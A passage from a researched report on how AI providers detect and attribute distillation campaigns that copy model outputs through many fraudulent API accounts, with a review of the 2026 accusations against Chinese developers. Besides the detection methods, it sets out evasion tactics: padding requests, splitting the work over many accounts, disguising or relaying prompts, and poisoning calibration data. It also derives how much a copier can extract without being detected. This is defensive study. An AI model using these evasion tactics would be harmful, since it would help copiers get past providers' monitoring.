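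If no explanation fits, the analyst reads a sample of the requests. Fifty are often enough to recognise a template in which only the subject changes. Anthropic's listed signs of distillation include repetition, a narrow focus and content that matches what is most valuable for training. The analyst should then check earlier windows from the same accounts. Repeated alarms are weaker evidence than they seem, because a customer with unusual but legitimate work will set off the detector every time.

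The analyst closes the case with a written reason, keeps monitoring the accounts, or passes the evidence to whoever decides on a response. Liu and colleagues recommend human review before any enforcement and a way for affected customers to appeal. When only one alarm in four is real, a company that suspended accounts automatically would mostly punish customers who had done nothing wrong.

### What to log and when to recalibrate

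To investigate an alarm, the company needs the text of each request along with its time, account, interface, model version and settings. For each window, it also needs a record of the requests included, the score, the threshold, and the versions of the encoder and the benign reference. Without the version records, nobody can later tell whether a score rose because traffic changed or because the company changed the detector. The record should also include the analyst's decision and the reason for it, because these show which kinds of benign traffic cause false alarms.

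The vectors are easy to store. A vector of 384 numbers takes about 1.5 kilobytes, so a day's vectors take 3 gigabytes and twelve weeks' worth take about 260. The company also needs to keep the text of its reference requests so that it can encode them again if it changes encoders, because vectors from different encoders are not comparable.

Thresholds go out of date as customers change what they ask. In Khilar's tests, thresholds set once on early weeks gave false alarms in 12% of later benign weeks, against an intended 1%. Shuffling past requests to build artificial benign windows also causes false alarms. It breaks up natural groups, such as students working on the same assignment or a company's scripts sending similar prompts, so real windows look more unusual than they are. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) found this with a different test, based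 on the timing of requests, in which a reshuffled baseline gave 2.3 times the intended rate of false alarms on real traffic.

Both works recommend calibrating on real past windows. Liu and colleagues instead sampled requests at random from a pool, so a provider that adopts their detector should change this step. This change may not be enough, because Khilar calibrated MMD on whole past weeks and still measured 11.6%.

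Product launches make recalibration risky. Customers ask a new model for new things, so the old reference produces false alarms and the operations team will want to replace it quickly. But new models also attract copiers. MiniMax, for example, quickly switched to a newly released Claude model. If the company builds its new reference from launch-week traffic, it may treat extraction as normal traffic.

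Liu and colleagues measured how contamination harms detection by mixing extraction requests into the benign reference. At 1% contamination, the false positive rate stayed at 1.1%, but the detection rate for windows containing 5% extraction requests fell from 60% to 31%. At 10% contamination, the detector flagged 94% of clean windows and none of the windows containing 10% extraction requests, because the clean windows now differed from the reference and the others matched it exactly.

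An extraction campaign that grows slowly can also become part of the past traffic used to calibrate the detector. Khilar simulated a campaign that grew over the eight-week calibration period, and detection fell from 95% to 12%. A threshold that allows 1% false alarms is the 99th percentile of past scores, so once more than 1% of past windows contain extraction, their high scores can set the threshold.

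The company can limit both problems by keeping a frozen copy of an older, trusted reference and comparing each new window with both the old reference and the new one. It can build the new reference from the requests of customers whose identity and purpose it knows, and investigate when the two comparisons give different results. It should also insert simulated extraction into test windows after each recalibration, because an absence of alarms can mean either that no extraction occurred or that the threshold has drifted too high.

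### What privacy settings and short retention prevent

Some business customers will only use a model if the provider agrees not to store their requests. The provider can still turn each request into a vector as it arrives, score the window in memory and delete everything but the score. But if that score raises an alarm, the analyst has no text to read and must work from the account's volume, timing and payment details. Keeping the vectors helps with scoring, but they can reveal what a customer asked about, so the provider should treat them as customer data. The provider could also negotiate a contract beforehand that lets it hold the text of flagged windows for a few days.

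A no-storage setting also limits the benign reference to requests from customers who permit storage. If hospitals and law firms refuse storage more often than other customers, their ordinary work will look unusual and cause a disproportionate number of false alarms. Copiers also have an obvious reason to choose this setting.

Short retention can also leave too few requests to analyse. If the invented company deletes requests after 30 days, an account must send 50 a day to fill a window of 1,500, and one that sends 20 a day never has more than 600 on record. Smaller windows can still reveal an account that only does extraction, but they are poor at finding extraction mixed with ordinary work. In sensitivity tests by Liu and colleagues, when extraction made up 10% of requests, windows of 100 requests caught 5% of cases, compared with 94% for windows of 1,500.

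Calibration needs an even longer history. Khilar sets thresholds from at least eight past weeks and compares each with the four weeks before it, so it needs at least twelve weeks of requests. The invented company could keep the old scores after deleting the requests behind them, but it would have to start again whenever it changed its encoder. It could also ask some customers for permission to keep a small reference sample for longer, with strict limits on who can read it.

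Deletion also limits what the company can learn after it finds a campaign. If it discovers one in the third month, billing records will show how many tokens the accounts bought from the start, but the company can examine only the last 30 days of requests to see which capabilities the copier was collecting.

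## Detecting one campaign spread over many accounts

A copier who expects a provider to monitor each account can divide the work among enough accounts that none stands out. Suppose the copier in the running example buys the 500,000 answers through 100 accounts instead of one. Each account then sends about 167 requests a day, a third of what the invented company's average customer sends, and takes nine days to fill a 1,500-request window. By then the campaign is 30% complete. With 1,000 accounts, each sends only 500 requests in the whole month and never fills a window.

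Most of the evidence lies in similarities between accounts, so smaller windows do not solve this. Khilar measures how much more concentrated a set of requests is than independent requests would be. If a copier splits its requests at random among K accounts, the excess concentration within one account is only about 1/K of the excess in the pooled requests. With 50 accounts, similarities between accounts make up 98% of the pooled excess. In Khilar's tests, detectors that examined one account at a time caught a 50-account campaign in at most 1% of weeks. Lee's detector in *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) classifies one user's session at a time. Lee had to leave out coordinated campaigns that combine several kinds of attack, because recognising one takes data from many accounts.

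A provider can reconnect the accounts through payment, network and device data, or through joint patterns in what they ask.

### Links in payment, network and device data

A provider links accounts by looking for details that independent customers rarely share, such as a payment card, a device identifier, a network address or an unusual setting in the software that sends the requests. It can then examine groups of accounts connected by these details, either directly or through other accounts. Anthropic found identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across the accounts it traced to DeepSeek. A link suggests that the same operator is behind the accounts, but does not establish who that is.

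A shared detail is better evidence of a link between accounts when unrelated customers rarely have it in common. If the copier adds 100 accounts to the invented company's 4,000, there are about 8.4 million pairs to compare (4,100 × 4,099 / 2). A detail that matches by chance in one pair in a million would give about 8 false links, while one that matches in one pair in a thousand, as a mobile operator's shared network address might, would give about 8,400. The company should give rare details more weight and be wary of linking accounts through a chain of different details. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares an office network with C, A and C may be unrelated.

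Copiers try to remove the links between their accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. Other links are lost when traffic passes through intermediaries. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* reports that cloud providers and third-party aggregators automatically jumble user metadata. *DAWN* (2019), which proposed a watermark for neural networks, recommended making trusted accounts harder to create, for example by requiring a verified phone number or credit card. Stolen and virtual cards have weakened that barrier, though each new account still requires some money or effort from the copier.

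Timing can connect accounts that share no card or address, because it reflects the software that assigns requests to accounts. Khilar's follow-up, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, uses only the moment each request arrives and the moment its answer ends. Suppose eight programs share 40 accounts, and each program waits for an answer before it sends its next request. At most eight requests are ever in progress, and when one account goes quiet another soon becomes busy. The total barely changes even though each account keeps starting and stopping. The follow-up measures this with the ratio

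R = Var(N) / Σ Var(Xᵢ),

where Xᵢ is the number of requests in progress on account i and N is the total across the group. Independent customers give an R of about 1. The eight programs give about 0.2 if each is busy 80% of the time.

Timing works best when the provider already knows some of the accounts. Khilar started from 20% of a campaign's accounts and ranked all the others by how well their timing fitted. With several common ways of assigning requests, 20 minutes of data were enough to rank a random campaign account above a random unrelated one 92% to 100% of the time. The figure fell to between 64% and 81% when the software used each account until that account reached a limit. Some arrangements leave no timing link. The ranking also worked perfectly on ten accounts that a legitimate company used to share one queue of work, so a timing link is not evidence of wrongdoing.

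### Patterns in what the accounts ask

In the main study, from October 2026, Khilar assumes that linking has failed and that the provider knows only which account sent each request and what the request said. Khilar used data from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and treated each scrambled network address as an account. Khilar designed and tuned the detectors on about one million user messages from April 2023 to April 2024, then ran them once, unchanged, on 17 later weeks of data that had not been used in the design. In each test, 50 colluding accounts replaced 50 ordinary ones and together sent about 1,640 requests a week. A detection counted only if the detector raised an alarm with the campaign present and raised none on the same window without it.

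Ordinary users also coordinate, usually unintentionally, as when students work on the same assignment. Every week, some group will be the most coordinated, so a campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most coordinated group of ordinary users. Khilar calls this limit the benign-coordination barrier. If the provider accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks, the barrier B is the score that the highest-scoring benign group exceeds in only that share of weeks. A campaign with score ψ triggers an alarm when ψ > B.

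The provider can measure B without having seen a campaign, but no algorithm can remove the limit. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, some benign group sends the same queries the campaign would send. A detector cannot flag the campaign without also flagging that group, so if its false-alarm rate is capped at α, its chance of catching the campaign is at most α/π. If α is 1% and such a group appears in 5% of weeks, even the best detector catches the campaign at most 20% of the time.

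Khilar's most robust detector turns each account's weekly requests into a vector, y, that describes how its mix of subjects differs from the previous four weeks' traffic. After removing any change common to all accounts, it compares each pair:

similarity(a, b) = (y_a · y_b) / (‖y_a‖ ‖y_b‖).

The detector divides by the vectors' lengths so that only their directions count. It also ignores each account's similarity to itself, because otherwise one customer who asks only about chemistry could dominate the result. It then selects the accounts whose vectors point in the most similar directions and scores them as a group. Khilar calls this hollowed selection because it empties the diagonal of the similarity table.

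Using only the direction of each account's vector helps against padding, in which the copier mixes ordinary requests into every account. If half the requests in each of fifty accounts are padding and the rest are about mathematics, the vectors are shorter but all still lean towards mathematics. Padding also makes the vectors vary more, so some padded campaigns go undetected.

### Results on the held-back weeks

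The table shows how often three of Khilar's detectors raised an alarm in the held-back weeks, as a percentage of tests. The two-scale test is an earlier version that takes vector length into account. Multi-outlier selection uses directions but scores up to 20 candidate groups instead of one.

| Traffic added to ordinary requests | Two-scale test | Multi-outlier selection | Hollowed selection |
|---|---|---|---|
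| None (false alarms) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Campaign of mathematics questions | 86 | 97 | 100 |
| The same campaign, half padding | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| Campaign made of real users' prompts | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Customer's mathematics test, ten accounts | 87 | 97 | 100 |
| Customer's mathematics test, three accounts | 88 | 93 | 34 |

Plain campaigns were therefore easy to catch. Hollowed selection's detection rate for padded campaigns was 50% to 57% across three versions. It rose to 89% with a different encoder and to 96% when Khilar tested each week's whole population instead of a sample of accounts. The false-positive rate was about twice the intended 1%, or about one false alarm a year for a company that ran one test a week. But this estimate is based on 17 weeks, only two or three of which had any false alarms.

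The two-scale test can detect a campaign without identifying most of its accounts. On the development data, at least 94% of the accounts it flagged were colluders, but these made up only 12% to 31% of the campaign, or 6 to 16 accounts out of 50. A provider that banned only the flagged accounts would leave most of the campaign running.

These detection rates also depend on the small size of the tested populations, in which colluders made up at least 14% of the accounts in each window. When colluders made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the intended rate. A 100-account campaign would be 2.4% of the invented company's accounts, so the company should not rely on query monitoring alone to find it.

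To study this failure, Khilar built larger populations by pooling accounts from different weeks. The two-scale test's detection rate fell from 100% when colluders were 20% of accounts to zero when they were 0.5%. The true set of colluders would still have scored above the threshold at every population size, but the test selected the wrong group to score. Multi-outlier selection found 93% to 100% of plain campaigns in populations of up to 10,000 accounts, but only with thresholds set from the test data, which a provider cannot do in practice. With thresholds set in advance, its false-positive rate was 5% at best.

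The data also differ from a commercial API's traffic because they are consumer chats, and a network address can cover a whole office or be one of several that a single person uses. The tests left out accounts with fewer than ten requests a week, which a patient copier might use to avoid detection. Coordination among ordinary users also changed over time. Khilar compared the strongest shared pattern in real weeks with the strongest one after shuffling requests among accounts. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the held-back weeks. Business customers who run scheduled scripts may be more coordinated than people chatting, which would raise the barrier to detection. Khilar released a script that computes this ratio from a provider's own logs, and running it is a sensible step before building anything else.

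### What it costs a copier to stay hidden

A campaign that escapes detection matters less if it collects little of value. To measure that value, Khilar trained a small language model on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from each kind of campaign and tested it on school mathematics problems. Before training, the model answered 3.5% correctly. Pairs from the plain, easily detected campaign raised its score by 10.4 points, and pairs from the half-padded one raised it by 7.6. A campaign made of real users' prompts, weighted towards mathematics, added only 2.2 points. The largest gain from a campaign that evaded every detector was 4.4 points, 42% of the plain campaign's gain. That campaign used mathematics problems that another model had rewritten to sound like real users' prompts, and the copier ran short of convincing ones.

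The 42% figure comes from one small student and one subject, with answers taken from existing data sets instead of a live teacher. The 4.4 points amount to about 18 of the 400 test problems. A different student, with some mathematical skill already, gained 9.8 points from 100 questions and no more from 900, and padding did not reduce its gain. It was probably learning how to present its answers. Staying hidden is therefore a serious handicap only when the copier needs many answers to teach its model a skill it lacks.

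A copier with its own users has a steady supply of convincing prompts. It can forward their requests to the provider's model and keep the answers, as Anthropic says Moonshot did through thousands of accounts. If the forwarded requests match ordinary customers' requests in mix and order, the α/π limit applies and no monitor that sees only queries can tell them apart. Khilar did not simulate this case, so how closely real relays match ordinary traffic is unknown.

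For other campaigns, disguise mostly delays detection. If the campaign continues from week to week, the provider can add up weak evidence until it is strong enough to act on. The average time this takes, in weeks, is about

ln(1/α) / D.

Here α is the chance of a false alarm that the provider will accept, and D measures how much the campaign tends to change a week's score. More exactly, D is the average of ln(P₁/P₀) over weeks with the campaign, where P₁ is the probability of the observed score with a campaign and P₀ is its probability without one. If α is 1%, ln(1/α) is 4.6. A D of 0.5 then gives a detection time of about nine weeks, and a disguise that cuts D to 0.05 increases it to 92 weeks. To catch the invented company's copier before its month ends, D would have to be at least 1.1.

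The formula describes the best possible test, assuming the provider knows both sets of probabilities and the weeks are independent. A practical version in Khilar's study took three weeks to flag a plain campaign that a simple weekly threshold caught in the first week. In that time the student's gain would have grown from 8.8 points to 12.7. But the slower test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, whereas the weekly threshold raised at least one within 16 weeks in a quarter of the runs without a campaign.

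The same reasoning limits how much a copier can collect without being noticed. Let p be the share of ordinary requests that would be useful to the copier anyway, and c the share in the campaign. When c is close to p, each request gives the provider about (c − p)² / 2p(1 − p) units of evidence. Over n requests, the campaign contains m = n(c − p) more useful requests than ordinary traffic would, and the total evidence is m² / 2p(1 − p)n. The copier stays hidden while this total is below ln(1/α), so the most it can add is

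m = √(2p(1 − p) n ln(1/α)).

In Khilar's data, p was 1.48%. Twelve weeks at 1,640 requests a week gives n = 19,680. With α at 1%, m = √(2 × 0.0148 × 0.9852 × 19,680 × 4.605), or about 51. A copier could therefore hide about 51 useful requests beyond the 291 expected if ordinary users had sent the same total. Because m grows with the square root of n, a copier who sends four times as many requests can hide only twice as many extra useful ones.

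The limit applies only if the provider knows which accounts to watch, so a copier facing a real monitor could collect more. It is also much less reassuring for a company with a specialised model, because its customers already ask much the same questions as a copier would. If 80% of the invented company's ordinary requests would be useful to a copier, a campaign of 500,000 requests with the same mix as ordinary traffic would get 400,000 useful answers.

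### Customers who look like copiers

Customers who test a model before buying are still easy to mistake for copiers, even with the best of these detectors. Hollowed selection flagged the mathematics test that was run from ten accounts exactly as often as the plain campaign. On the development data, customers running a broad test of general knowledge triggered the two-scale test in only 2% to 7% of weeks, so the risk is mainly to those who test one skill intensively. Lowering the false-positive rate on ordinary weeks would not protect these customers, because their requests really are coordinated.

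Khilar also simulated an active test, in which the provider slows down a flagged group in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether other accounts take over the work. Choosing the weeks at random prevents coincidences in traffic from biasing the result. When about half the colluding accounts were in the flagged group, the test caught every campaign that moved its work to other accounts. But it also flagged a benign team that shared a queue of work among 20 accounts in 82% to 98% of runs. The test would take twelve weeks and give legitimate customers in the flagged group worse service, which are serious drawbacks when the result shows only that some accounts work together.

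An analyst who receives such an alarm must therefore find out who the customers are and what they are doing. The analyst may learn this quickly from account records if the accounts openly belong to one company with a registered evaluation. Accounts that appear unrelated but share a payment card and a narrow set of prompts are more suspicious, because an honest testing team usually has no reason to hide that it is one customer.

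### Combining links with query analysis

Query analysis performs much better when linking data has already revealed part of a campaign. In populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, Khilar assumed that the provider knew 30% of the colluders, then used the hollowed table to add the 50 accounts whose requests were most similar to theirs. This recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign. Without known colluders, hollowed selection had found almost nothing at these sizes, because it failed to identify which group to look for. The known accounts supply that information.

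For a 50-account campaign, the provider would need to start with 15 accounts, perhaps linked by two or three reused cards. The result also depended on favourable conditions. Khilar set the thresholds from the test data and assumed the provider knew the campaign's size. A real provider would have to decide how far down the list to go, and going further would include more innocent customers. The provider should treat the list as accounts to review.

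The search can also start from a query alarm. Suppose an alarm flags ten accounts at the invented company. Ten accounts form only 45 pairs, so a detail that matches by chance in one pair in a thousand would produce any false links less than 5% of the time. Across all customers, the same detail produced about 8,400 false links. A shared network address can therefore be good evidence within a flagged group, even though it was useless for searching the whole customer base.

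This calculation assumes that the accounts are otherwise unrelated. A customer's testing team may share an office network, a company card and a set of questions, so all three matches would have the same innocent cause. The analyst should look for matches that a testing team would not produce, such as one payment card used for accounts registered under different company names.

To do any of this, the company must be able to join billing, network and query records by account, although different teams often hold them. It also needs to test whether the combined method works. Its own past cases are a poor test because they include only the campaigns it noticed. In Lee's synthetic data, a detector scored 0.993 out of 1 against the true labels but 0.313 against the incomplete labels that a real safety team would have. A fairer test is to spread a simulated campaign over test accounts that make up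 about 2% of all accounts, and count how many of them the analysts find.

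## Attributing a campaign and sharing what was learned

Attribution means establishing who is behind a campaign, with a stated degree of confidence. A provider can close a group of linked accounts for breaking its terms without knowing who runs them. It needs a name only to go further, for instance by suing the operator or asking a government to act.

### From linked accounts to a named operator

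An accusation that a company copied a model combines several claims, and evidence for one may do nothing for the next.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts work together | Shared cards, devices, timing or prompt templates | A customer's testing team, or unrelated customers of one reseller |
| A company's staff run them | Company network addresses, or staff names in request data | Employees acting on their own, or details planted to mislead |
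| The company trained a model on the answers | Subjects and timing that match its releases, or tests on the finished model | Both models learned from the same public data |
| A government knew or gave the order | Internal documents or intercepted messages | None of the company's contacts with officials concerned the campaign |

Attribution starts with the list of accounts. Analysts should set aside any account connected to the rest by only one weak link, because it may belong to an unrelated customer whose details can lead them to the wrong company. They should also copy the payment, network and request records before anyone closes the accounts. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, so an early ban may disrupt the investigation more than the campaign.

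Most network addresses in a campaign lead only to a proxy service. Investigators learn more from details the operator forgot to hide, such as a request sent directly from an office network. In February 2026, Anthropic traced accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers through request metadata, the technical data that accompanies each prompt. It also matched metadata from another campaign to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models.

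The size of the bill can help show whether an employer approved a campaign, which a match to an employee does not show by itself. At the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange that Lambert assumed, and the invented company's price of $10 per million tokens, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would have cost $340,000 to $850,000. Few employees would pay that themselves. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have cost $15,000 to $38,000, which a small team might spend without asking anyone senior.

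Analysts also compare the campaign's timing with product releases. Anthropic checked the MiniMax campaign against that company's public product roadmap, having detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. A prediction of this kind is worth more than a match found by searching past releases. Suppose six rival developers each release a model every 60 days. The chance that a particular one releases something in the 14 days after a campaign ends is 14/60, or 23%. The chance that at least one of the six does is

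1 − (1 − 14/60)⁶ ≈ 80%.

An analyst who looks for a match afterwards will therefore usually find one.

Analysts can combine different pieces of evidence by multiplying odds:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if X is the operator) / P(evidence if someone else is).

Suppose the invented company thinks 20 rivals are equally likely to be responsible, so the odds against rival X are 19 to 1. It then finds requests from servers that X rents, which it judges 50 times as likely if X is the operator. The odds become 50 to 19 in favour, a probability of 72%. A timing match that is three times as likely if X is the operator raises the odds to 150 to 19, or 89%. The ratios are guesses, but writing them down lets a colleague challenge them. Multiplying them assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. If one reseller supplied both a payment card and a network address, those two details should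 count as one piece of evidence.

Another provider may have the detail that identifies who ran a campaign. Anthropic says that industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms corroborated some of its findings. A provider that asks for help should send the technical details without the suspect's name, since a partner that knows the name may agree simply because it has no better candidate.

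US intelligence standards separate how likely a claim is from how good the evidence for it is. "Likely" means a probability of roughly 55% to 80%, while "high confidence" describes the quality of the sources and reasoning. A provider's report should give both the likelihood and the confidence level for each claim in the table, since the provider may have excellent evidence that the accounts work together and very little about who gave the order.

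### The disclosures of 2026

Google and OpenAI publicly reported attempts to clone their models within days of each other in February. Google described a single campaign that sent over 100,000 prompts to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Google blamed companies and researchers in general terms, while OpenAI named DeepSeek in a memo to US lawmakers on 12 February. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using "obfuscated methods" to get round its defences and "free-ride" on American models. Just Security quotes a further allegation that DeepSeek employees "developed code to access U.S. AI models".

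On 23 February, Anthropic described 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It claimed high confidence in all three attributions, citing correlated network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure details and, in some cases, its partners' observations.

The US government took up the accusation on 23 April in Michael Kratsios's memorandum NSTM-4, discussed earlier in the estimate of exposure. CNAS quotes its finding that "foreign entities, principally based in China" were running the campaigns. Kratsios referred to tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Uren lists four promises in the memo: to share information with companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold the operators accountable. A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according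 to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. Anthropic had named the same three companies in February.

*Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting Claude's responses. CyberScoop puts the total at 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fraudulent accounts over six weeks. On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make its Kimi K3 model.

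The NSA, CISA and FBI published advisory AA26-251A on 8 September. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), and lists the American models each allegedly copied. The agencies say that the six companies took billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that distillation was the "critical core" of their development. They add that the Chinese government was "likely" aware.

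Anthropic's own threat report followed within days. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) puts the total at nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, one of which had links to Moonshot and used Claude to analyse surveillance-camera images. The largest, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba and labelled GTG-16005, accounted for 151 million. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* that those exchanges took place between May and July 2026. They may include some of the 28.8 million from the June accusation, so the two figures should not be added. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists Xiaomi and Zhipu among the developers named, and stolen credit cards and API keys among the means of access.

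On 30 September, OpenAI published its account of the July campaign to extract hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the extraction pattern, and by 28 July, when it stopped the campaign, there were 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. This statement is more careful than most of the others because it limits the accusation to the accounts OpenAI thought it could explain.

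The campaign against OpenAI averaged four prompts per user over two days, whereas the Alibaba campaign reported in June averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account over six weeks, or 27 a day. Monitoring the volume of each account would not detect either campaign. OpenAI could search for a recognisable technique, but a provider could not do this if the attackers asked ordinary questions.

The growth in Anthropic's totals, from 16 million exchanges in February to nearly 200 million in September, is harder to interpret. Copiers may have increased their efforts, but Anthropic had also improved its detection and may have found activity it would previously have missed.

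### What outsiders can check

Anthropic wrote in February that it was publishing to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". It released counts, descriptions and one approximate prompt, but no network addresses, account records or sample of the metadata. Outsiders can therefore judge whether its reasoning is plausible but can't reproduce the analysis. OpenAI gave no technical evidence for its attribution to Moonshot and told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, which supports OpenAI's account of how the campaign worked but isn't evidence of who ran it.

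Providers have good reasons to withhold some details. An operator who learns that a payment pattern gave them away will change the pattern. A provider could still let an independent examiner inspect the records under a confidentiality agreement and publish a conclusion. This would be a small burden on the provider and would make the attribution much more credible.

The advisory is easier to test because it gives dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve listed models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The table compares those dates with the public release dates of ten of the listed models.

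| Listed model | Public release | Available before R1? | Available by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Borderline |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
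| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not exactly match the name of any OpenAI product. Of the ten entries in the table, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have contributed to the original R1, and three came out after the stated period ended. The sentence as published cannot be right. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of both models that DeepSeek issued later in 2025. They may also have merged several campaigns into one sentence.

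The agencies say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, a month before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so again only a later version of M2 could have benefited. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download and use, so distilling it would not be extraction. StepFun's dates fit, because every model on its list was public by the end of the stated period. The errors show that nobody checked the list carefully, which is a reason to give its other details less weight, but they do not show that DeepSeek or MiniMax is innocent.

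The claim about the Chinese government has the least support. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) found no direct evidence in the advisory of state direction and describes government awareness as an inference. If the advisory uses "likely" in its usual intelligence sense, the agencies see at least a one in five chance that the government did not know.

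There is also less independent evidence than the number of accusers suggests. According to SecureWorld, the advisory cites MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and proxy networks with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic had published both details in February, so the agencies may simply be repeating Anthropic on those points. The case against Moonshot is the best corroborated, because Anthropic and OpenAI named the company separately, seven months apart, over campaigns on different systems. But the two companies exchange information about extraction, so OpenAI's analysts probably knew of Anthropic's suspicions when they examined their own logs.

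### The replies and the charge of lobbying

Uren reports that the Chinese Embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations in April "pure slander". *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that by 18 September China was warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models. Little evidence had been published, and neither reply addresses it.

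Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment in July, but one of its employees, Randy Xian, replied on X. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his argument that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". This argument works well against the claim that K3 was built from Fable 5, but less well against the advisory's claim that Moonshot used Fable 5 data in training K3, because developers add such data in the last stages. The fine-tuning run in the exposure estimate took 440 chip-hours, which 100 chips would complete in under five hours. A model of K3's size would need much longer, and Moonshot would also have had to collect and check the data, but two weeks could be enough for a late improvement.

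Other critics accused the United States of hypocrisy. Asia Times points out that the American company Thinking Machines Lab began the later training of its Inkling model with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot releases its models' weights for others to use, so the comparison depends on whether permission was given. Shen also reports that AI experts called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, which bears on whether copying is theft but not on whether it happened.

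The charge that the disclosures served lobbying is well supported. A section of Anthropic's February post argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. OpenAI addressed its memo to lawmakers and, as The Decoder notes, also used it to point out how much electricity capacity China was adding and how fast ChatGPT was growing. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI's follow-up in November called for legislation and tighter export controls, alongside the news that the company was banning thousands to tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week.

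The logs can still be accurate even if a provider has a motive to publish them, and it is embarrassing for a provider to admit that competitors have been copying its product for months. The motive matters most when the companies make claims that their logs cannot support. Anthropic's argument about export controls depends on how much the copying helped Chinese developers, which the disclosures do not measure, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes. A reader can therefore reasonably accept that the campaigns took place, treat the attributions as probable, and set aside the policy conclusions until other evidence supports them.

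### What an indicator contains

An indicator is a technical detail that helps others recognise the same operator. A network address alone is nearly useless to a recipient, who also needs to know when it was in use, what the accounts using it did and how sure the sender is. The table shows an indicator that the invented company might send.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type and value | Coded identifier of a payment card |
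| Seen | 3 to 19 March, on 41 accounts registered under nine company names |
| Behaviour | Repeated template asking for graded answers in one speciality |
| Confidence | High that one operator controls the accounts; operator unknown |
| False matches | None among 4,000 other customers |
| Expires | After 60 days |
| Handling | For use only inside the receiving company |

The expiry date protects people unconnected to the campaign. When an operator uses residential proxies, an IP address may belong to a different household a day later, so a recipient who blocks it for a year will mostly block innocent people. Card identifiers last longer, though operators can change them quickly by using disposable virtual cards.

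The handling line usually follows the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that security teams use to indicate how widely information may be shared. TLP:RED restricts it to named individuals, and TLP:CLEAR lets anyone pass it on. The September advisory is marked TLP:CLEAR, which allowed WaterISAC, a centre that shares security information among American water utilities, to forward it to its members within two days (*Joint Advisory*, 2026).

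### Who receives it

Other developers and cloud platforms can search their own accounts for the same card or template. Cloud platforms may be the only ones able to connect requests that an operator spread over several models. Anthropic says it sends indicators to other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the relevant authorities.

OpenAI shared information about the July campaign with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. OpenAI had reason to do so quickly because it believed other companies' models had the same weakness. A warning about a weakness is easier to share than an accusation because recipients can test their own systems without agreeing on who was responsible.

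Resellers and routing services may be the most useful recipients of a provider's findings, because they can identify the customer behind a group of requests. They are also the riskiest, because a dishonest one will warn that customer. A provider should ask an unfamiliar reseller for information about particular requests before revealing what it knows.

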